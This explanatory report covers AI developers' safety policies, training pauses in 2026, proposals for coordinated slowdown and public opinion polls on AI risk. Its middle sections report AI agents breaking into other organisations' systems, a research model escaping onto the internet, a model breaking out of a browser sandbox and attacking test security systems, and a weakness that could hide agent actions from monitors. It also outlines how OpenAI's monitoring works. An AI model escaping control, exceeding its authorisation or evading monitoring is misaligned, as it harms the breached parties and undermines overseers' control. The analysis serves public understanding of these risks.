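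The model's most important assumption may be that waiting makes AI safer, because each month of safety research reduces the danger of every later stage. Gan set the size of this effect using another of the AI Futures Project's judgements, that a system of safety checks would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. If research didn't reduce the danger, delay would only prolong the exposure to it, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the companies down. The model is therefore useful for showing how one company's restraint differs from a rule for all, but not for working out how many months to wait.

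The common rule in the model maximises the companies' joint profits without counting harm to everyone else, so companies that agree among themselves may choose a rule that is worse for the public than competition would be. BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen, for example, agreed to limit the size of the tanks that hold the fluid for cleaning diesel exhaust. Smaller tanks left more room for luggage, which buyers notice, but the cars used less fluid per mile and polluted more. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had revealed the arrangement.

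## How AI companies decide when to release

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have published rules for when a model is too dangerous to release. If competition makes these companies careless, it should show in the parts of those rules that cover rivals, and in how the companies acted when their own models became dangerous in 2026.

### What the rules say about rivals

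OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two levels of dangerous capability. A model has "High" capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm worse, and "Critical" capability if it could open up new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one. A group of OpenAI's safety managers reviews the safeguards, but the company's leaders make the final decision.

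The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI promises to confirm first that the danger has really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level.

The rule makes some sense, because once a rival sells a model that helps people make a biological weapon, anyone who wants that help can get it from the rival, and OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm. But if every company followed the same rule, each could lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company. Each step would add little risk, but the least careful company would eventually set the standard for everyone. The promised public acknowledgement would at least let outsiders see this happening.

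Critics objected to the clause when it appeared, according to Fortune (2025). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post by one critic, argues that the framework as a whole "isn't much of a commitment" and points out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. OpenAI had to work out a response sixteen months later.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its ability to control them. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes the new version as saying that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*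 (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's argument requires that pausing alone would make the world less safe, not just that it would do little good. In Gan's model of the AI race, a single cautious company still reduces the danger somewhat. A lone pause would make the world less safe only if the company that paused lost something that was protecting everyone, such as its influence over the rules or its ability to study the newest models. That could be true of a company whose safety research others copy. However, any company can believe this about itself, and a company that doesn't want to pause has a strong motive to believe it.

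Both policies make safety depend partly on what rivals do, as we would expect from the competition argument. OpenAI's clause allows it to weaken its safeguards after a rival has released something dangerous, while Anthropic's revision allows it to continue because a rival might release something dangerous. In 2026 OpenAI published a separate document on how it meets its legal duties in California and Europe, which described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation. By 18 August OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's Critical levels, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

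### The pauses of 2026

| Decision | What prompted it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training | Its agents' break-in at Hugging Face | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest planned run |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6 Astra | Tests of the model's hacking ability | 7 August to 3 September, with restrictions afterwards |
| Anthropic pauses riskier training environments | Probably its own models' break-ins | Several weeks |
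| Meta delays a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Unclear |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | A research model's escape onto the internet | 20 September to 1 October |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests | The planned October release was off |

The first pause was a response to the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company immediately stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earns high scores. Engineers used the pause to isolate the training systems better and extend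 monitoring.

OpenAI's new monitoring uses automated detectors to check the model's internal activity at every word or fragment it produces. The detectors pass anything suspicious to other systems, which investigate it. If these systems find a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by whatever it monitors, and says the whole effort has caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

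On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when told only the goal. Axios reports that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and suggests that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its models because of its hacking ability. OpenAI was acting on a suspicion, since it did not conclude that Astra was Critical until 1 September.

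OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra broke out of a well-protected web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. In another test, it combined several operating system flaws to turn an ordinary user account into one with complete control. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws during a test meant to involve only known ones.

*Path to Astra* also argues that Astra was safe enough to release. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the forbidden hacking requests in a set designed to get around its restrictions, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore failed to refuse about one request in twelve, though other filters might have caught those. OpenAI also tested whether models given very hard tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56 per cent of the tests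 and Astra in none. That is encouraging, but the document doesn't give the number of tests, so readers can't work out how high Astra's true rate might be.

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it announced the delay. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced hacking features. OpenAI also warned ordinary users that the safeguards might sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. It released Astra knowing that this would annoy some customers, which suggests that it did not care only about sales. But OpenAI also judged for itself whether its safeguards were good enough.

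Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations' systems, slowed some of its work in the same period. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, disclosed that the company had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. By mid-September, Meta had also delayed a model. In ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, mentions the delay but implies that the industry as a whole doesn't need to slow down.

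### Eleven days in September

Reports differ on why OpenAI paused training again in September. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* connects the decision to agents that had gone beyond their instructions on American government websites over the summer. In one case, agents found digital keys to Department of Education data but collected only public information. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, a few hours after disclosing these incidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* instead attributes the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

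The dates fit the second explanation better. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that it resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after pausing it. The pause must therefore have started on 20 September. The Press Trust of India gives the same date for the model's escape, and OpenAI told the public about the government websites five days later.

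Before resuming, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its own research systems. They succeeded, finding unknown flaws in widely used software, moving between systems that were supposed to be separate, and reaching the live internet. OpenAI repaired what they found and reported that it saw no easy way for an agent to get out while hiding from the monitors. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, described a weakness from an earlier review that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

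OpenAI disclosed on 23 October that it had restarted training 22 days earlier. Until then, anyone, including a rival deciding whether to slow down too, could have wrongly believed that the pause was still in force. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of racing companies, restraint is harder to sustain when each company learns late what the other is doing.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI more. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company gave up a public release planned for October because its own tests, rather than a report from an outside victim, showed that the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

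### Whether rivals slowed too

In August, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back some training, apparently because each had found that its models had broken into someone's computers. There is no sign that either slowed because the other had. When OpenAI paused in late September, its competitors carried on. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into the pause, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, with restricted access at first.

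A launch shows only that a company had finished a model, so it's weak evidence about how fast the company was training the next one. METR's assessment of Anthropic is better evidence. It covered a period that included part of the August slowdown and all of OpenAI's September pause, and METR still found that Anthropic's progress had sped up. Pausing some training environments for a few weeks evidently didn't stop the company's overall research from speeding up.

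OpenAI's two general training pauses add up to 25 days. A lot of work continued during them, so they didn't delay all of the company's progress by that long. If they had, and if a model's time horizon doubles every four months, the horizon would be about 13 per cent shorter than without the delay. That's a real sacrifice for a company in a close race, but it would be almost invisible on a chart of the past two years.

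### Proposals to slow down together

Calls for AI developers to slow down together began well before these incidents. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes two from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking developers for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no leading developer paused. In October 2025 the institute called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it.

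In 2026 some AI companies joined the calls to slow development. Axios reports that in June Anthropic called for a global pause. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that developers let independent evaluators work inside their companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these whatever its competitors did.

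According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs the rival xAI, posted "Dario is right". Zuckerberg seemed less keen, judging by his remarks about Meta's delay. President Trump rejected guardrails, saying that the only one AI needed was a strong and smart president.

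The promise that Altman matched is the easiest of the three to keep, because evaluators inside a company don't in themselves slow it down. They could still make a later agreement possible by telling each company whether the others were keeping to it. The second step is harder, partly because an agreement among competitors to hold back a product may be illegal. Carmakers were fined for such an agreement over diesel exhaust.

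On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies are to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company could comply with every part of it while developing its models as fast as it can. An honest auditor might still help with a different part of the problem by making bad test results harder to hide.

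### The complaint about incumbents

Critics such as David Sacks, who accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", argue that regulation favours large companies. If outside audits, monitoring and legal advice cost $20 million a year, they take 0.2 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion, but 40 per cent at one that earns $50 million. A speed limit for all companies would also tend to keep them in their current order, which benefits whoever is ahead.

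Lawmakers can avoid much of the burden on small companies by exempting them, as California did when it put the heaviest duties in its AI law on the largest developers. An exemption works as long as small companies can't build very dangerous models. If they can, lawmakers must either burden small companies or leave some very dangerous models exempt.

The complaint explains why a large company might support regulation, but it doesn't explain the pauses very well. When OpenAI stopped training, it gave both large and small competitors a chance to catch up. OpenAI may have hoped that a reputation for caution would give it more influence over future rules, but cancelling a flagship product would be an expensive way to gain that influence.

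### The argument about China

The most common objection to slowing down in the United States is that China would not slow down too. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which warned that an American halt would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed out that the head of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, had announced plans to invest over $53 billion in pursuing superintelligence.

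*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and sets out the case for racing in detail. AGI is AI that is at least as good as the most competent people at every mental task. The case for racing assumes that AGI is possible soon, that it would let the country controlling it dominate all others, that a country's safety depends on who gets it first, and that some other country is racing or will race. Many supporters add that the best way to learn how to make powerful AI safe is to study it once it exists, so slowing down would also delay safety research.

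On these assumptions, two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example, each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither races than if both race.

This leaves out the danger of the race itself. Suppose that each country that races has, independently, a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs both countries *C*. (Fifteen per cent is the risk that Roussel and colleagues assume for a racing country, based loosely on surveys of researchers.) The first country's payoffs then become:

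| | The other country pauses | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| **It pauses** | 3 | −0.15*C* |
| **It races** | 4 − 0.15*C* | 2 − 0.2775*C* |

If *C* is below about 7, racing is still better whatever the other country does. If *C* is above about 16, pausing is better even if the other country races, because a second racer would add too much danger. Between 7 and 16, each country should do whatever the other does. The exact values mean little, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intended only the order of their numbers to matter. But the example shows that the objection about China is much stronger against the United States pausing alone than against a joint pause. In the middle range, a country would be right to refuse to pause alone but accept a joint pause that it could verify.

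Roussel and colleagues reach similar conclusions with a fuller model that accounts for how far ahead one country is and how sure both are that superintelligence can be built. Racing is most attractive when the countries are nearly level. When one is well ahead, it may choose to pause while the other races to catch up. Roussel and colleagues argue that a joint pause is becoming more likely because people increasingly regard a loss of control as very harmful. Their evidence for this is mostly open letters and opinion polls, which don't show what the leaders in Washington and Beijing believe. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which wants the ban.

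Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner of a race would dominate everyone else, and they stress that a country's conduct affects whether its rival races. If American officials announce that they are in a race, Chinese officials have a reason to join it. But if China would race anyway, the United States would give up an advantage by holding back and would prevent only part of the danger.

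None of this is a good argument against the pauses that have happened, because China can't gain much more than eleven days from an eleven-day pause at one company.

### What 272 experts thought

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked experts how much harm competition between AI developers might do. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, read one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

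Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, from a list of 24. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the following five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carried on as before, and once assuming that they made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risk.

"Competitive dynamics" covered companies and states that race to develop and use AI, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. Its average severity if nothing changed was 3.49 out of 5, tied for highest with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. The experts gave it a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe (95 per cent confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6). With pragmatic efforts, that chance fell to 7 per cent, while the chance for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5 to 12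 per cent.

The experts seem to have thought that competition was among the worst dangers and that ordinary measures could more than halve its chance of ending in catastrophe. Neither conclusion is very solid. The fifth risk on the list scored 3.44, so the order at the top hardly matters. When all the experts could choose the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics wasn't among the five most popular choices. The researchers also left "pragmatic" efforts almost undefined, so one expert may have imagined an international treaty and another a few safety audits.

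The word "catastrophic" also needs care because it covered not only more than a million deaths but also financial losses of more than $100 billion, which are far easier to imagine within five years. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good records do, and that worried experts may have been more likely to take part. Only 20 per cent of those invited directly or nominated by colleagues completed the survey.

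Saeri and colleagues attribute the results to a problem of incentives, because a developer that slows down bears all the disadvantages while others get most of the benefit. The experts held developers and governments mainly responsible for addressing the risks, and considered users and the public the most exposed to them. These opinions predate the events of 2026 and can't show how a developer behaves when it finds out that its own model is dangerous.

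### Why the companies stopped

A company racing as fast as it could would not have stopped training twice in three months or given up a major release. But a company can stop for reasons other than concern about a shared catastrophe. The victim of a break-in can sue, and break-ins attract politicians' attention. When OpenAI held back Astra, the Trump administration was already working on a process for evaluating models before release, and Axios reports that OpenAI voluntarily told the administration about the delay. A company in that position might pause mainly to avoid stricter rules.

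The Hugging Face incident seems to have changed how OpenAI monitors its models. Before the break-in, the company was already watching its coding agents and the training runs it considered riskiest, but not every training run or test in which a model used tools. It extended the monitoring only afterward. OpenAI had known enough about the danger to build the system, and competition may have discouraged it from paying to use it everywhere. But an incident also provides evidence, and people who honestly thought a precaution unnecessary may change their minds when they see what happens without it, even if they don't fear lawsuits or regulators.

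Decisions that companies based on tests are more informative, because nobody outside had been hurt. OpenAI delayed Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on this basis, although both decisions came after the Hugging Face break-in, when everyone was watching. In June 2026, a month before the break-in, Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for hacking. One of its managers told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative".

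Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have been good business. A company that hires an AI agent to tidy up its accounts doesn't want the agent getting into the payroll system, and will notice if it does. In terms of the heater example, many buyers can recognise this kind of care, so competition rewards it. Astra's hacking ability is different because many customers would have been glad to have it, and most of the danger fell on people who had never bought anything from OpenAI.

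The restrictions on Astra are therefore the best evidence that something other than sales influenced these decisions, whether concern for outsiders or fear of the government. The evidence would be much stronger if OpenAI kept the restrictions after a rival had offered the same abilities to everyone, since its own rules would then allow it to relax them.

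## What the public knows about AI's dangers

By the autumn of 2026, most Americans wanted AI companies to slow down. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that societies fail to notice danger, but people can worry about AI without knowing what it can do or letting that worry affect how they vote.

### The autumn polls

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and in September an Anthropic researcher quit because he feared AI could wipe out humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and that 86 per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Given four options for the pace of development, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated,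 and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down.

Most other pollsters got similar results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll described in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. About 8 in 10 people told AP-NORC that it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which two-thirds thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI.

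People agreed less about a full pause. In a Politico poll reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 48 per cent favoured one and 31 per cent wanted development to continue unabated. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows that the parties also differed on how serious the danger was.

| Pollster | Dates in 2026 | Who answered | One result |
|---|---|---|---|
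| Politico and Public First | 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | 48% want to pause AI development |
| CBS News and YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Most want to slow AI, not stop it |
| Reuters and Ipsos | 17–20 September | 1,277 adults | 39% think AI is having a negative impact on society |
| The Economist and YouGov | 18–21 September | Adults | 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans call AI's risks "very serious" |
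| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | 64% think AI is developing "too fast" |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Adults | 53% expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 adults | 57% call AI bad for society |

### How wording changes the answer

The share of people who seem to fear extinction depends mostly on the question. In the ABC poll, 33 per cent saw a "high risk" of human extinction from AI, less than half of Quinnipiac's 73 per cent. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters described in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27 per cent thought extinction was likely. In March, YouGov asked about "a technology" without naming AI. In another survey, YouGov asked people in several Western countries to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list.

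| What people agreed with | Share |
|---|---|
| They are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival (Quinnipiac) | 73% |
| The risk of AI destroying humanity is at least moderate (Politico) | 63% |
| They are concerned that a technology will end the human race (YouGov) | 41% |
| There is a high risk of human extinction from AI (ABC) | 33% |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain) | 27% |
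| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity (Politico) | 17% |
| AI is among the three likeliest causes of human extinction (YouGov, several countries) | 9–16% |

These answers may be consistent. A homeowner can worry that her house could burn down, and buy insurance, while thinking a fire very unlikely. In answering Quinnipiac's question, people could express concern about a possibility, whereas those asked whether something is "likely" have to judge its probability. Anyone choosing from a list has to weigh AI against other dangers, and between 53 and 65 per cent of people in each country picked nuclear war. Someone who ranked AI fourth might still be quite worried about it.

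Poll results also depend on whether people can avoid choosing a side. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative impact on society and 11 per cent thought it was positive, while the other half weren't sure or didn't answer. In the ABC poll three weeks later, 57 per cent called AI bad for society and 42 per cent called it good, which left almost nobody undecided. If the two samples held the same opinions, then out of every 50 undecided people, about 18 chose "bad" and about 31 chose "good". This comparison is rough because the questions differed slightly, but it suggests that many people have no firm opinion until a pollster makes them choose. In both polls, though, more people thought AI was bad for society than thought it was good.

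Comparing results from different pollsters can also suggest a trend that isn't there. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports that 59 per cent of voters told Fox News in January that AI was moving too quickly. In May, 71 per cent of Americans told YouGov (2026) that it was moving too fast, and in September 64 per cent told AP-NORC the same. Each pollster had its own sample and wording, so these differences are not good evidence that alarm rose in the spring and fell after the break-ins.

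### Before and after the summer

To show whether opinion has changed, a pollster must repeat the same question, and comparable long-run data on AI is rare, according to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* The best repeated question for the summer is Quinnipiac's, which asks whether AI will do more harm than good in daily life. In March, 55 per cent expected more harm than good, up 11 points in a year, according to *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026). In September, 53 per cent did. The difference is within the margin of error, so the summer's incidents seem to have changed this opinion very little.

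Reuters and Ipsos found that the share of people who thought AI was having a negative impact rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, the highest since they began asking in March. But if both samples were about the same size, a difference that large would appear by chance more than one time in ten. The August poll came after the break-in at Hugging Face, so the rise, if it is real, may have more to do with September's warnings than with the break-in. The title of YouGov's September article also claims a rapid increase in concern.

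Much of the increase in concern is older. Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the full series:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
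| Republicans | 45% | 45% | 59% | 55% | 50% | 49% |
| Democrats | 31% | 31% | 46% | 46% | 51% | 56% |

The big jump came between 2022 and 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The total has hardly moved since then, although AI has become far more capable. People may have become used to the technology, or the question may measure a general attitude to AI that doesn't depend on the latest model.

The total has stayed flat, but Republicans, who used to be more worried than Democrats, are now less worried. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and September 2026, concern about extinction rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals and went from 45 to 44 per cent among conservatives. Liberals were already growing more concerned about AI before the summer's events. In Pew's 2026 survey, conducted from 22 to 28 June, before the Hugging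 Face break-in, 63 per cent of liberal Democrats were more concerned than excited, up from 45 per cent in 2023.

Young people have grown more wary of AI too. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited, the first majority in that age group. Since young adults tend to use AI more than older people, unfamiliarity can't fully explain their concern.

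Americans are also more worried than most. When Pew asked its question in 25 countries in 2025, about half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with a third in the typical country and only 16 per cent of South Koreans. Britain looks more like the United States. In April 2026, King's College London (2026) found that, of 2,000 British respondents, 41 per cent were afraid of AI, 48 per cent would rather avoid it and 24 per cent thought it was positive for humanity. A society can evidently adopt AI with much less anxiety than Americans feel, though the surveys don't show whether South Koreans know less about the dangers or expect greater benefits.

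### What people know about how AI fails

Nearly everyone has heard of AI, but fewer people claim to understand it. In a YouGov survey, 12 per cent of Americans said they knew a great deal about it, 40 per cent a fair amount, and 46 per cent little or nothing. Respondents were rating their own knowledge, and the experiments on exponential growth showed that such ratings can be unreliable.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, tested knowledge more directly. They recruited 960 Americans online in August 2025 and asked them to imagine a chatbot called Waso, which produces text and images. They wrote 24 scenarios, most based on real incidents, to illustrate 12 kinds of failure. In one, the user is having a friend with a nut allergy to dinner, and Waso suggests a recipe that contains nuts. In another, the user's dog has diarrhoea, and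 Waso recommends putting the dog down and lists clinics that will do it. Eight specialists checked which kind of failure each scenario represented.

Each participant saw one scenario. Half read only how someone was using Waso and described something that might go wrong. The others also read what went wrong and judged how likely it was in real life. Everyone described a possible consequence and said who should deal with such harm.

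People mostly thought of failures they could see on the screen. Among those who had to imagine a failure, 27.8 per cent of answers mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output and 26.7 per cent mentioned made-up information. Participants rarely brought up deliberate misuse, how developers collect training data, or developers' lack of openness about what a model can and can't do. One participant thought AI was "non biased and fact based". Li and colleagues conclude that people can be good at using AI while knowing little about how companies build and release it.

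This is reasonable evidence of what comes to people's minds, but weaker evidence of what they don't know. Participants had to name only one thing that could go wrong, so someone who knew about the copyright disputes could still have written that the chatbot might make something up. Most scenarios also made the participant the user, which Li and colleagues admit may have discouraged people from thinking of malicious users. And when participants read about misuse in a scenario, they usually found it believable. Everyone who read about classmates using Waso to write their essays rated this very likely.

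The participants were also unusually familiar with AI. Ninety-three per cent had used generative AI and 85 per cent had used ChatGPT, compared with 34 per cent of American adults in a Pew survey. People who use AI less may be worse at spotting its mistakes, but they may think more about how it is built and run. Non-users mentioned problems with data collection more often than users did, and one described the technology as "built on the theft of intellectual properties".

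An agent that breaks into a company's computers is also very different from a chatbot that gets a recipe wrong, and the polls provide only weak evidence of whether people know that such a break-in has happened. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. In the ABC poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, more than for any other danger reported. These answers fit what happened in the summer, but someone who had never heard of Hugging Face could give the same answers after watching a film about hackers. Some people also say they followed news that they only half remember.

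A pollster could test what the public knows about AI's dangers by asking whether an AI agent has ever broken into another company's systems without being told to, and by including some invented incidents to identify people who are guessing. Until someone does this, we will know much more about how worried people are than about which dangers they have in mind.

### How specialists' views differ

People who work on AI are generally more hopeful about it than the public. In 2024 Pew surveyed over 5,000 American adults and more than 1,000 experts who had published on AI. It found that 56 per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. The experts were also less likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs (39 per cent, compared with 64 per cent of the public).

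Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, summarise that survey and add one of their own, with 76 academics and industry professionals and 212 members of the public. Among the academics and professionals, 31 per cent were in favour of companies training AI on copyrighted work without the owners' consent, compared with 4 per cent of the public. Among the public, 74 per cent were strongly convinced that AI can't be creative, compared with 32 per cent of the academics and professionals.

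Neither gap is a good measure of public ignorance. A novelist who objects when a company trains a model on her books may understand the process well, and the practitioners benefit from having more data. The disagreement about creativity is partly about what the word means. Loakman and Lin recruited participants, mostly in Europe, through university email lists, social media and a survey-exchange website, so their percentages don't represent either group as a whole.

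*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that people became more worried about AI after an evening event at Harvard in March 2026, which suggests that the public's worry does not come only from a lack of information. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes, then discussed his argument with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised objections, and took questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after.

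The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50.5 per cent beforehand to 56.9 per cent afterwards. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but the survey offered only seven ranges, so a small shift in answers could move the median a long way. Among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. Among the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 2 lowered it.

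The people in the audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and their estimates were already far higher than those of AI researchers. In a 2023 survey, researchers gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, though the Harvard question also told people to assume that nobody would seriously restrain AI companies. Soares, who was the main speaker and co-wrote the study, had an obvious interest in the result. No comparison group heard a different speaker, and an hour with a persuasive optimist might have made people less worried. Nobody checked whether the change lasted.

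The study therefore shows that newcomers change their minds more easily than people who know the arguments, but not that the newcomers' views became more accurate. This finding is also a reason to be careful with the national polls, since many respondents know about as much as those newcomers did.

### Whether the fear exceeds the evidence

Some people think the public is now too frightened. A third of Americans see a high risk of extinction, while the median AI researcher put the chance at 5 per cent. The public is also more pessimistic than the experts about jobs. Slovic's work on dread would predict this reaction to a technology that seems uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic. The summer's incidents were serious but don't appear to have killed anyone.

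The comparison with the researchers is weaker than it looks. People who told ABC that the risk was high didn't give a number, and some might well call a 5 per cent chance of extinction high, since few people would board an aircraft with a 5 per cent chance of crashing. Researchers also disagree. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone an expert at forecasting its effects, and people who expected it to end in disaster may have chosen other careers.

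The most common fears also have the most evidence behind them. In the ABC poll, more than twice as many people saw a high risk of hacking as saw a high risk of extinction, and AI agents have already hacked into several organisations. Quinnipiac found that 52 per cent worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own. That order seems sensible, since criminals already have motives to misuse AI.

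The public seems most mistaken about AI's benefits. In the ABC poll, 38 per cent saw little or no chance that AI would make people more productive, and only 34 per cent saw a big chance that it would make everyday tasks easier. Yet Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that 48 per cent of voters already used AI at least once a month, for purposes such as research, writing and professional tasks. People may be right to fear AI and still underestimate what they would lose by restricting it.

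### Why concern doesn't become votes

People who worry about AI may still consider other issues more important. In the poll Jain describes, only 6 per cent of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction and still didn't put it in their top two. Expecting extinction apparently made almost no difference to how people ranked AI. Going by the rounded figures, about 7 per cent of those who expected it named AI, compared with 5 or 6 per cent of everyone else.

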